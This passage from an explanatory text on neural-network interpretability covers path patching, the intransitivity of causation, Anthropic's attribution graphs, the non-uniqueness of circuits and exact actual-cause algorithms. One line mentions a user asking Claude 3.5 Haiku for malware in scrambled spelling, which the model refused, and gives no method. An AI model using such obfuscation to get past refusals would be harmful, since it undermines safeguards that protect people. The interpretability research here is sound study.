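They also tested what information passes along some of these edges. When they patched the duplicate-token and induction heads so that their outputs indicated the wrong position for "John", the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads mainly pass on the repeated name's position rather than the name itself.

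Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single edges to any set of paths from input to output. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to what it received:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times in this formula, once for each path through the network. If we treat the four appearances as separate inputs, we can change one path and leave the others alone. If f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, and x is 1, the output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Changing x to 0 only on the path through f₀ and then f₁ gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Changing it only on the path that goes from f₀ straight to the output gives 9 + 0 + 1 = 10. The first layer therefore contributes 8 through the second layer and 2 directly.

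To test a proposed trace, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues feed the original input to the paths in the trace and a different input to all other paths. If the trace contains everything that matters, the output should stay the same. They applied this test to the standard account of induction, a model's ability to continue "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" with "athan". In that account, a previous-token head marks "athan" as coming after "N". When "N" appears again, an induction head finds the mark and copies "athan".

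The test used a small network with two attention layers and no MLPs. A score of 100% means the network's loss, its error in predicting the next token, stayed the same on every token, and a score of 0% means the trace did no better than one that left out the induction heads.

| Paths in the trace | Score |
|---|---|
| The standard account | 28.2% |
| Also include first-layer heads that pass on the token at their own position | 48.6% |
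| Also allow matches of up to three tokens instead of one | 55.2% |
| Also let one head favour tokens that have already appeared, whatever came before them | 73.5% |

They found the last addition by looking at where the trace did badly, often on repeated names such as "Newport". The components and edges in the standard account are real, but it leaves out most of what the induction heads do in this network.

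The test measures whether a trace is sufficient, so a trace can score highly without being complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that if identical components decide an output by majority vote, a trace that includes any majority of them gets a perfect score.

### Dependence does not pass along a chain

Even when we have tested every edge in a chain, the start of the chain may not have caused the end. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, discusses an example from Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder, and would have died otherwise. But the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive, since the hiker would also have survived if it had never fallen.

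The same thing can happen in a network with two neurons, A and B, and an output y:

- B = ReLU(2A)
- y = 1 + B − 2A

On this input, A is 1 and the output event is that y is positive.

| Intervention | B | y | Is y positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | yes |
| A ← 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| B ← 0 | 0 | −1 | no |
| A ← 0, but only in the input to B | 0 | −1 | no |
| A ← 0, but only in the direct input to y | 2 | 3 | yes |

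A changes B, and B is necessary for the output event, but A has no effect on the output because it lowers y by 2 directly and raises it by 2 through B. A graded measure doesn't help, because y is exactly 1 with or without A. This is an extreme version of the self-repair in which a later neuron offsets part of an earlier head's contribution.

Path patching can find both routes, but only if we test them separately. The fourth row is like a case where a boulder falls but the hiker doesn't see it. If we change both routes together, the output stays the same, so a trace that leaves out both would get a perfect score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept this, and treat sets of paths whose effects roughly cancel as unimportant.

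Whether A is an actual cause depends on the choice of variables. With only A, B and y in the model, A does not meet Halpern's modified definition, because holding B at 2 and setting A to 0 gives y = 3. If we add a variable for the copy of A that goes straight to the output, we can hold that copy at 1 while setting A to 0. This gives y = −1, so A becomes an actual cause. Path patching in effect treats every edge as such a variable.

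Lewis's definition of causation in terms of chains would make the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival. Hitchcock argues that we don't need chains to deal with backups such as the second assassin. We can instead hold fixed the fact that the backup did nothing, as with Billy's miss.

### When dependence does pass along

Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, gives conditions under which the inference is safe. Suppose A is a but-for cause of B, and B is a but-for cause of C. Then A is a but-for cause of C if two further conditions hold:

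- For every value that B can take, some value of A would produce it.
- Every causal path from A to C goes through B.

The hiker's case fails the second condition, because a boulder can also kill a hiker directly. The first condition rules out another kind of case, in which a dog bites a bomber's right hand and the bomber presses the detonator with the left hand instead. The bite caused the left-handed press, and the press caused the explosion. But the bomb would have gone off without the bite, because the explosion depends on whether anyone presses the detonator at all, and the bomber would have pressed it either way.

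Halpern also gives a weaker condition that is sufficient and necessary. Some alternative value of A must lead to a value of B such that the two values together change C. But checking this in a network takes the same run as setting A to that value and looking at C, so it doesn't save any work.

Mueller argues that these conditions will seldom hold between neurons. Many neurons feed into B, so A alone probably can't set B to every value in its range. Many paths from A to C also usually bypass B. With two layers of 1,000 neurons each between A and C, a million paths connect them, not counting those through the residual stream.

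Dependence would be more likely to pass along if B were a bottleneck. Mueller suggests that the whole residual stream between two layers could serve as one, although it is hard to interpret. That would satisfy the second condition but not the first, since one neuron can't set the whole stream to an arbitrary value. A could still change only a part of the stream that doesn't affect the output.

### Which causes should a trace keep?

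One option is to keep only components that affect the output. In the network above, the trace would then include B but not A, so it wouldn't show what caused B. As Mueller points out, it makes little sense to say that a hiker ducked and survived without mentioning the boulder. The alternative is to keep every local dependence by including any component that affects another component in the trace, but the graph then quickly becomes too large to read.

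Mueller's example comes from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues had used sparse features as components to trace how it predicts "4" after a list with items numbered 1, 2 and 3. They found two mechanisms, one that copies earlier parts of the list and one that promotes the next item in a sequence. The second depends on a feature in a layer-3 attention block that responds to succession in general. The circuit had no edges leading into this feature, so it didn't explain how the model recognises a sequence.

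Mueller ran the same search again but changed the target from the difference between two logits to the activation of the succession feature. This revealed two chains that lead to it:

| Layer | Numbers | Commas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Specific numbers | All commas |
| 1 | Sequences of numbers in any order | Commas in lists of numbers |
| 2 | Increasing sequences of numbers | Commas and items in comma-separated lists of numbers |

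The new graph also suggests that the feature responds mainly to *numeric* succession, which was not clear from the original circuit. But the graph includes features for numbers in a certain citation format, probably because the test data contained many such citations. Mueller thinks these features reflect the data more than how the model continues a list.

This is one feature in one small model, and Mueller labelled the features by inspecting them. The results show only what affects the succession feature. Because counterfactual dependence isn't always transitive, they don't prove that the number detectors were necessary for the model to predict "4".

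Mueller advises keeping at least some local dependencies if the aim is to understand how a model will generalise. For editing or pruning a model, keeping the components that affect the output may be enough. More varied test data could help filter out features that matter only for a few inputs.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for tracing a single output of a language model back to the words of the prompt. The method starts with local dependencies and prunes them to produce an attribution graph. Anthropic, which developed the method, applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models.

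Because MLP neurons are hard to interpret, the method first replaces the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce their outputs using few active features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token. For Haiku, the figures were 30 million and 235.

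The replacement model is the network with these features in place of its MLPs. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, all of which the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

That is too inaccurate to explain individual outputs, so Ameisen and colleagues build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They add back the difference between each MLP's real output and its reconstruction, and freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each position) and the factors used in layer normalisation. These changes guarantee that the local model reproduces the original's output exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

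The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the reconstruction errors. An error node has edges leading out of it but none leading in, so the trace stops there. Because of the freezing, each edge has a simple meaning:

contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

For example, if a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the letter D, it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the second feature's input. The sum of all such contributions is that feature's total input, before its activation threshold applies.

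In one case, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path led to features that promote the word's first letter in the right place in the acronym, and then to features that promote "DAG".

### Pruning and scoring the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. A node's influence on the output is the total strength of all the paths from it to the output. If N is the matrix of rescaled edges, these totals come from

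N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

Default pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges.

A node can have high influence on an output without being necessary for it. If we apply the formula to the network with A and B and ignore the constant, half of y's input comes directly from A and half comes from B. All of B's input comes from A, so A's influence is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the maximum. But removing A leaves y unchanged. The graph would still keep A, which corresponds to the boulder in the hiker example. Keeping the boulder helps explain why the hiker ducked, but it is misleading in a list of necessary causes.

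Two scores measure how much of the graph's influence comes from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that we can trace back to the prompt. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, giving more weight to influential nodes.

Errors compound along a path in the replacement score but not in the completeness score. Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from errors, and the feature gets half of its input from the prompt and half from errors. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The completeness score is a weighted average of the shares that don't come from errors, with a weight of 1 for the output and 0.8 for the feature, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8 ≈ 0.67.

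On one prompt, a graph from the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph from ordinary transcoders, which handle each layer separately, scored 0.78 and 0.37. The cross-layer graph probably scored higher on replacement because its paths are shorter. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders.

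But shorter paths can also hide real steps. One graph built with ordinary transcoders contained a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this merging can hide a process in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other. If the original network uses such a process, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of the trace despite its better score.

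Pruning lowers the completeness score because removed nodes count as errors. These are the results for another acronym:

| Share of influence to keep | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The score measures shares of influence within the local replacement model, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that the graph contains 70% of the causes. It also differs from circuit completeness.

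### Checking the graph by intervention

Since the graph describes a replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing features in the original model. In Haiku, the graph for "36+59=" showed separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit now matched that of 9 + 9, while the size of the answer was still about right. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 in 59 should have given 92, with the last digit from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

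In these interventions, Ameisen and colleagues usually reversed a feature's activation, for example from 3 to −3, because removing the feature by setting its activation to zero often didn't change the answer. Features never have negative activations in normal use, so such results don't establish that the output needed the feature. The researchers also usually changed groups of similar features together and chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect.

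Some of the predictions could hardly fail. The interventions keep attention patterns frozen, so if the graph has an edge from one feature to another, changing the first will almost certainly change the second. Predictions about the effects of that change further along the chain are the real test of the graph.

A broader test compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect of removing the first feature. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation was 0.72. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the models diverged more with each further layer, so a long chain in a graph is less reliable than a short one.

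Anthropic released the method for use on open models in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. The library's PyPI page, *circuit-tracer*, still lists error nodes among the sources of influence. Users can check a graph by setting features to any value. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the work.

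### What the graphs leave out

The most serious omission is attention. With the attention patterns frozen, a graph can show what information moved between positions, but not why. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model output "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out the induction step, in which a head attends to "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt". Path patching could test this step in a much smaller network.

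For a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless". They suggest attributing each attention score to pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

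Error nodes can also hide most of a computation. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and Haiku refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which made it impossible to trace the refusal back to the prompt.

By default, the graphs include only active features, but an output can also depend on a feature being *inactive*. Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know what kept the "can't answer" features off. Leaving those features out of the graph is like tracing the story of Suzy and Billy with no variable for whether Billy's rock hit. Ameisen and colleagues found the missing features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". That works when researchers already suspect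 which contrast matters, but a model can have tens of millions of inactive features on any prompt.

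## Checking whether a different circuit would explain the output as well

Attribution graphs can leave out large parts of a computation and still predict the effects of interventions, so a quite different graph might do just as well. The same problem affects circuits that have passed removal tests. Suppose three components, A, B and C, all have a value of 1, and the output has the same form as the loan decision:

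y = A ∧ (B ∨ C)

If we keep only A and B, y is still 1, and if we remove only A and B, y falls to 0. The circuit {A, B} passes both tests, but so does {A, C}.

When removing a circuit destroys an output, the output must have depended on something in that circuit. But it may not have depended on the whole circuit, and other circuits may contain the same essential part. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it, and some researchers now ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense.

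### Every explanation of a very small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They searched in two ways, the first of which started with circuits. They ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and many neurons allowed more than one interpretation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both its inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on, and 0.9 when both are on. The neuron is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.3 as "on", but an AND gate if we count only values above 0.7. On average, each circuit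 had 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

The second way started with algorithms for XOR, which can be computed as "p or q, but not both", as "p without q, or q without p", or by many other formulas. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms by looking for neurons that could represent each one's intermediate steps. A match was perfect if copying those neurons' activations from another input always had the same effect on the network's output as the corresponding change had on the algorithm's output. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and the search found 159 ways to map them onto its neurons.

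When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but going beyond four gates did not reduce them further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

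The circuit counts are high partly because the test was lenient. A circuit only had to give the right answers in isolation, with no test of what happened when it was removed, and a circuit that contained another one counted separately. But even choosing the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation.

### Searching again after removal

One check is to delete the circuit and search the rest of the model for another. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, did this with circuits that distinguish people from things. For example, "The victim was examined by the" should lead to a person, whereas "The victim was blinded by the" should lead to a thing. In four language models, they compared the average logit of several hundred nouns for people with that of several hundred nouns for things. They then took the smallest circuit that restored at least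 85% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

After Punzo and colleagues removed this circuit, the best new circuit found in a second search restored only 0.04% of the difference. When they removed only the 20 highest-ranked edges, the best new circuits restored between 1.6% and 5.6%, depending on the model. They caution that these results don't rule out every form of distributed redundancy. Finding a backup might require a different objective, different data or a much larger set of edges.

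The second search also had little chance of success, because with the 20 edges removed, the whole remaining network restored only 1.4% to 5.6% of the difference. Such a search also can't find an alternative that shares an essential edge with the first circuit. In the example with A, B and C, removing {A, B} removes A, so a second search would miss {A, C}. One of the most important edges in the animacy circuits runs from the input to the first MLP layer, and many alternatives would probably need it too.

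Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, discourage overlap instead of forbidding it. Their search looks for a small set of edges that does the task alone and without which the rest of the network fails. When they search for a second circuit, they add a penalty for using edges from the first. These are two of the circuits they found for the two-name task in GPT-2 small:

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy of the circuit alone | Accuracy of the rest of the network |
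|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| Second | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

Both circuits pass the removal test, since guessing would give 50%. They share 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the edges found in at least one of them. Two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46 edges, though Chen, Jin and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance.

Across 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, but those 11 alone produced the right name on more than 90% of prompts, which suggests that the circuits share a mechanism. Three of them alone scored 86.7%. Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that no single one of the three is indispensable, because removing any one from the whole network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, although removing any two lowered it to about 31%.

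The three edges run from the input through the first MLP layer to an attention head in layer 10, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the right name's score in the intact network. With its other inputs set to zero, the head probably attends to every word equally. It would then lower the score of "John", which appears twice, more than that of "Mary", which appears once. If so, the tiny circuit gets the right answer by counting names, which isn't how the whole network appears to do it.

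When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed all three edges from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. New searches that banned these edges found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. But when the researchers separated the prompts by whether the repeated name came first or second, they found accurate circuits without the edges. A search for a different circuit can therefore fail because the prompts are mixed, even when alternatives exist for each kind of prompt.

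### Every subset of twelve neurons

For a small enough group of neurons, we can test every subset instead of searching. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Ömer Tekin Yavuz does this with groups of 12, which have 4,096 subsets each. The model answers two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where it has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selects 12 influential neurons and patches in their activations from the simpler question of who the main character is. In this example, the answer counts as "flipped" if "Simba" then scores above "Scar".

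| Model | Answers that the whole group flipped | Of these, answers that two non-overlapping subsets could each flip |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve randomly chosen neurons never flipped an answer. The smallest subset of the full group that flipped an answer had between one and eight neurons, so the full group was never necessary for the flip.

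Alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Non-overlapping subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original logit difference was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was 4 or more. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, and the sample is small. Still, the pattern is expected because the neurons' effects were roughly additive. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the difference by 1. If the difference is 2.5, any three neurons can flip the answer, and the 12 contain four separate sets of three. If it is 6.5, a flip takes seven neurons, and the 12 can't contain two separate sets of seven.

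These subsets are alternative ways to *change* the answer, not alternative circuits that each produce it. If changing either of two sets is enough to remove "Scar", the answer depended on both, and naming only one would leave out a cause. But the patch also adds information. It typically raised the logit for "Simba" by 4.1 and lowered the logit for "Scar" by 3.7, so a flip doesn't come only from losing what the neurons originally contributed.

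Another experiment in the same study shows why it helps to vary the replacement value. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities, and setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the logit difference by 27%. The drop was similar on new questions, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz instead replaced the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the logit difference barely changed. Those activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing the neurons removed a constant that the model relied on, and the experiment found no sign that they carried information about Paris in particular.

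The two replacements sometimes give similar results. For neurons selected by zeroing on the two-step questions, Qwen3-1.7B's logit difference fell by 1.31 times its original size with zeros and 1.37 times with resampled values.

### Other inputs, new samples and random circuits

Most search methods average each edge's importance over all the example prompts and return one circuit. As *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out, they never test whether the examples share a mechanism, and they can't return two circuits if the examples use different ones. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so researchers should search each template separately. It also introduced a new way of scoring edges, which produced circuits that overlapped across new samples at least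 as much as those from a widely used gradient-based method.

Technical settings can matter even more. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), researchers studying a Llama model on a number-comparison task changed both the replacement value and the way they combined scores across examples. The new circuit's overlap with a typical one was only 0.086, where 1 means identical.

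Some searches are much more consistent. *Certified Circuits* (2026) finds circuits in image classifiers that are guaranteed to be stable under limited edits to the dataset, and their average overlap across random seeds was 0.973. The animacy circuits also overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0 across three samples. But this agreement shows only that a method is consistent, because a search that always finds {A, B} will miss {A, C} even if it explains the output equally well.

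Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied many of these choices together, running 15,840 combinations of settings on the two-name task in GPT-2 small. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. Mahale also turned each circuit into a standard statement about which layers were responsible. About 48% of these statements named early layers and 44% named late ones.

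Part of the low overlap comes from differences in size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit can overlap with a 10,000-edge one by at most 0.1%, even if the larger circuit contains all of it.

Size can also distort comparisons with random circuits. Among circuits of equal size, two discovered circuits led to different statements 27% of the time, compared with 42% for two random ones. When Mahale pooled circuits of all sizes, the figures were 73% and 68%, so the search looked worse than chance. This happened because large random circuits involve every component and therefore all lead to the same statement. The searches find real structure, but two analysts could still easily disagree about where it is.

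Outperforming random circuits is easy, since random edges may not connect the input to the output. Another control is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. It lists several interpretability methods, including circuit discovery, that can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

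### When different circuits do the same thing

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different circuits work differently. They gave five Pythia models a sequence of five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The correct next word was the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands and added a mixed condition. With three samples for each condition and model, they found 75 circuits.

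With the circuit removed, the model's accuracy was 0% in 69 of the 75 cases, and in the other six it got at most one of 225 prompts right. Every circuit also did better than 100 random circuits of equal size. By these tests, every circuit was necessary.

Yet the circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366. Repeating the search within a band gave an overlap of only 0.385, so most of the variation came from the search itself rather than from differences in how the model processes rare and common words.

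The differences had little effect on performance. A circuit from one sample did almost exactly as well on another sample from the same band. Edges selected for only one band helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. In all but the smallest model, edges selected in at least three of the five conditions were enough to reach nearly the full circuit's accuracy. Circuits had a small accuracy advantage on their own band, of 0.016 to 0.029, but it was no longer significant when the researchers replaced the missing activations with zeros or means. These replacements also badly damaged many of the circuits, though, so there was less of an advantage to detect.

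Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because in two of those models the best layer for the swap was the last one, where the stream should already contain the answer, however the model arrived at it.

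A control experiment makes the overall result more convincing. The researchers trained small networks either to copy a word from the prompt or to look up the answer in a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In the six networks where a separate test confirmed that these two rules used different components, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21. Edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when they are as different as copying and memory.

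A test of subject–verb agreement gave similar results. The circuits differed between bands, but edges specific to one band helped the other bands 94% to 99% as much as they helped their own.

### Does non-uniqueness defeat the causal claim?

On one reading of these results, a circuit that passes the tests may not be the cause, since many other circuits would have passed them too. If one analyst points to early layers and another to late layers, neither conclusion can be relied on by itself. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Claims based on patching assume, among other things, that the circuit contains every causal pathway and that the patch doesn't activate a dormant one.

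Alternatively, the circuits may be redundant descriptions of one mechanism. The Pythia results support this for copying. The evidence from Chen, Jin and colleagues is harder to interpret. They argue that their alternative circuits, unlike backup heads, are all active in normal operation, but they tested each circuit with everything else set to zero. This test shows what a circuit can do alone, but not what it did in the intact network.

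Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they create variants of two models by altering parts outside each model's circuit, then check whether internal activations are as similar across the two sets of variants as within each set. On the two-name task, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. However, the method needs a circuit to start with, and they used it to compare models, not rival circuits in the same model.

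Stricter criteria could also reduce the number of candidate explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions when a network has several pathways that are each sufficient. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states, with a justification for anything left out. As a pragmatic alternative, they also consider accepting several explanations as long as they help people predict and control the network.

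Non-uniqueness is less of a problem for claims about necessary causes than it first appears, because the definition always gives a single list of actual causes once we fix the variables, their allowed values and the output event. In the network y = A ∧ (B ∨ C), two circuits pass the tests, but the list contains only A by itself, and B and C as a joint cause. We can derive both circuits from this list, as we could with the loan applicant's features. An analyst who calls {A, B} "the cause" has combined a but-for cause with only half of a joint cause.

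However, the full list would not settle how to interpret the components, because a neuron that fits the descriptions of both an AND gate and an OR gate would still fit both descriptions.

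## Computing every cause of an output exactly

The simplest way to find every actual cause is to test every combination of interventions. In each trial, we either change each variable except the output, hold it at its actual value, or let it follow its equation. The changed variables are the candidate cause, and the held ones are the contingency. If the output event disappears, the candidate meets condition AC2. Of the candidates that meet AC2, we then discard any that contain a smaller one that also meets it, so the remaining candidates satisfy AC3.

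The story of Suzy and Billy has four such variables, so there are 3⁴ = 81 ways to assign the roles, and with 20 variables there are about 3.5 billion. These figures assume yes-or-no variables, which have only one other value to try. Two algorithms from 2026 find the same list with less computation, provided the model is small and fully known.

### Checking a single cause

Checking even one proposed cause is hard in the worst case, and how hard depends on the version of the definition. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) establishes the complexity for the 2005 version and reports earlier results for the 2001 version. Halpern established it for the modified version.

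| Version | Checking any set of variables | Checking a single variable |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, or NP-complete if all variables are yes-or-no | The same, because causes can always be single variables |
| 2005 | D₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Modified (2015) | D₁ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

A problem in D₁ᵖ involves checking that one thing exists and that another does not. In this case, there must be alternative values and a contingency that together remove the output event, and there must be no smaller set that would also work. A problem in D₂ᵖ has the same two parts, but each is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

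The modified version is easier because a single run can confirm AC2, given the alternative values and the contingency. The earlier versions had an extra clause that required the output event to still occur under many other combinations of settings, as long as the candidate kept its actual value. When every held variable keeps its actual value, as in the modified version, this clause is always true and needs no check.

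Finding the right contingency is still hard, which Halpern proves by turning a logic puzzle into a causal model. The model takes any formula with n yes-or-no variables and adds a switch that sets all n variables to its own value. The output is 1 only if the switch is on and the formula is true. The switch is off, so every variable and the output are 0. If we turn it on, every variable becomes 1 except those we hold at 0, so choosing a contingency is the same as choosing values for the formula's variables. The switch is therefore a cause of the output being 0 exactly when some choice makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a choice exists is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

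Some models avoid this difficulty. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) proves that checking a cause under the modified definition takes only polynomial time in a fault tree, a diagram of how the failures of parts combine into the failure of a system. In a tree of AND and OR gates, no failure can block another, so repairing one part never makes another fail. Holding other parts at their actual values therefore never helps to prevent the system's failure, so we can ignore contingencies. To check whether a set of failures is a cause, we repair them all and see whether the system works. We then repair all but one, leaving out each in turn, to see whether every repair was needed. But neural networks have negative weights, so one component can block another, as Suzy's hit blocks Billy's.

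A complete list of causes can also be very long, even if we can check each entry quickly. In the unanimous vote of 21 people, each of the 352,716 sets of 11 votes is also an actual cause, because changing 11 votes is just enough to reverse the result.

### Working backward from the opposite outcome

The algorithm of Woydt and colleagues, called TrAC and published in November 2026, starts from the outcome that did *not* happen:

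1. Work backward through the equations to list every combination of values that would give the opposite outcome.
2. Generate candidate sets from the output's ancestors, the variables that influence it directly or through others.
3. Split each set into a cause and a contingency in every possible way, and check each split against the list of combinations.
4. Discard any cause that contains a smaller one.

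For the bottle, the opposite outcome is BS = 0, meaning it survives. Without any intervention, BS = SH ∨ BH, so SH and BH must both be 0. Suzy hits whenever she throws, so ST must be 0. If Suzy doesn't hit, Billy hits if he throws, so BT must also be 0.

An intervention removes an equation and the requirement that came with it. If we set ST and BH ourselves, the bottle survives only if both are 0, but BT can take either value because it affects the bottle only through BH. Step 1 therefore has to update the list for each candidate set, though TrAC can reuse the part of the calculation between the set and the output.

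TrAC generates the sets by starting with the output alone. At each step, it either keeps a variable or replaces it with its direct causes, and it can also drop variables. Replacing the bottle with its direct causes gives the two hits, {SH, BH}. Replacing Suzy's hit with her throw gives {ST, BH}, and so on back to the throws.

TrAC only needs to test sets in which each member has a route to the output that avoids the other members. {ST, SH} is not such a set, because Suzy's throw can reach the bottle only through her hit. Of the 15 non-empty sets of ancestors, eight meet the condition: the four single variables and four of the pairs. No single variable works without a contingency. The pairs give these results:

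| Pair | Needed for the bottle to survive | Change both | Change the first, hold the second | Change the second, hold the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST, BT | Both 0 | works | fails (BT was 1) | fails (ST was 1) |
| ST, BH | Both 0 | works | works (BH was 0) | fails (ST was 1) |
| SH, BT | Both 0 | works | fails (BT was 1) | fails (SH was 1) |
| SH, BH | Both 0 | works | works (BH was 0) | fails (SH was 1) |

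Six splits work. Two of them show that Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit are each enough on their own, with Billy's miss held fixed. The other four change both events in a pair, and step 4 discards them because each pair contains one of Suzy's two events.

TrAC's advantage over a forward search is clearer when variables have many values. With yes-or-no variables, it may look like a roundabout way to run the same tests. But if a candidate cause has two variables with ten values each, a forward search may have to try up to 99 alternatives for every contingency, whereas TrAC checks once whether the list contains any suitable combination.

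### Why the list is sound and complete

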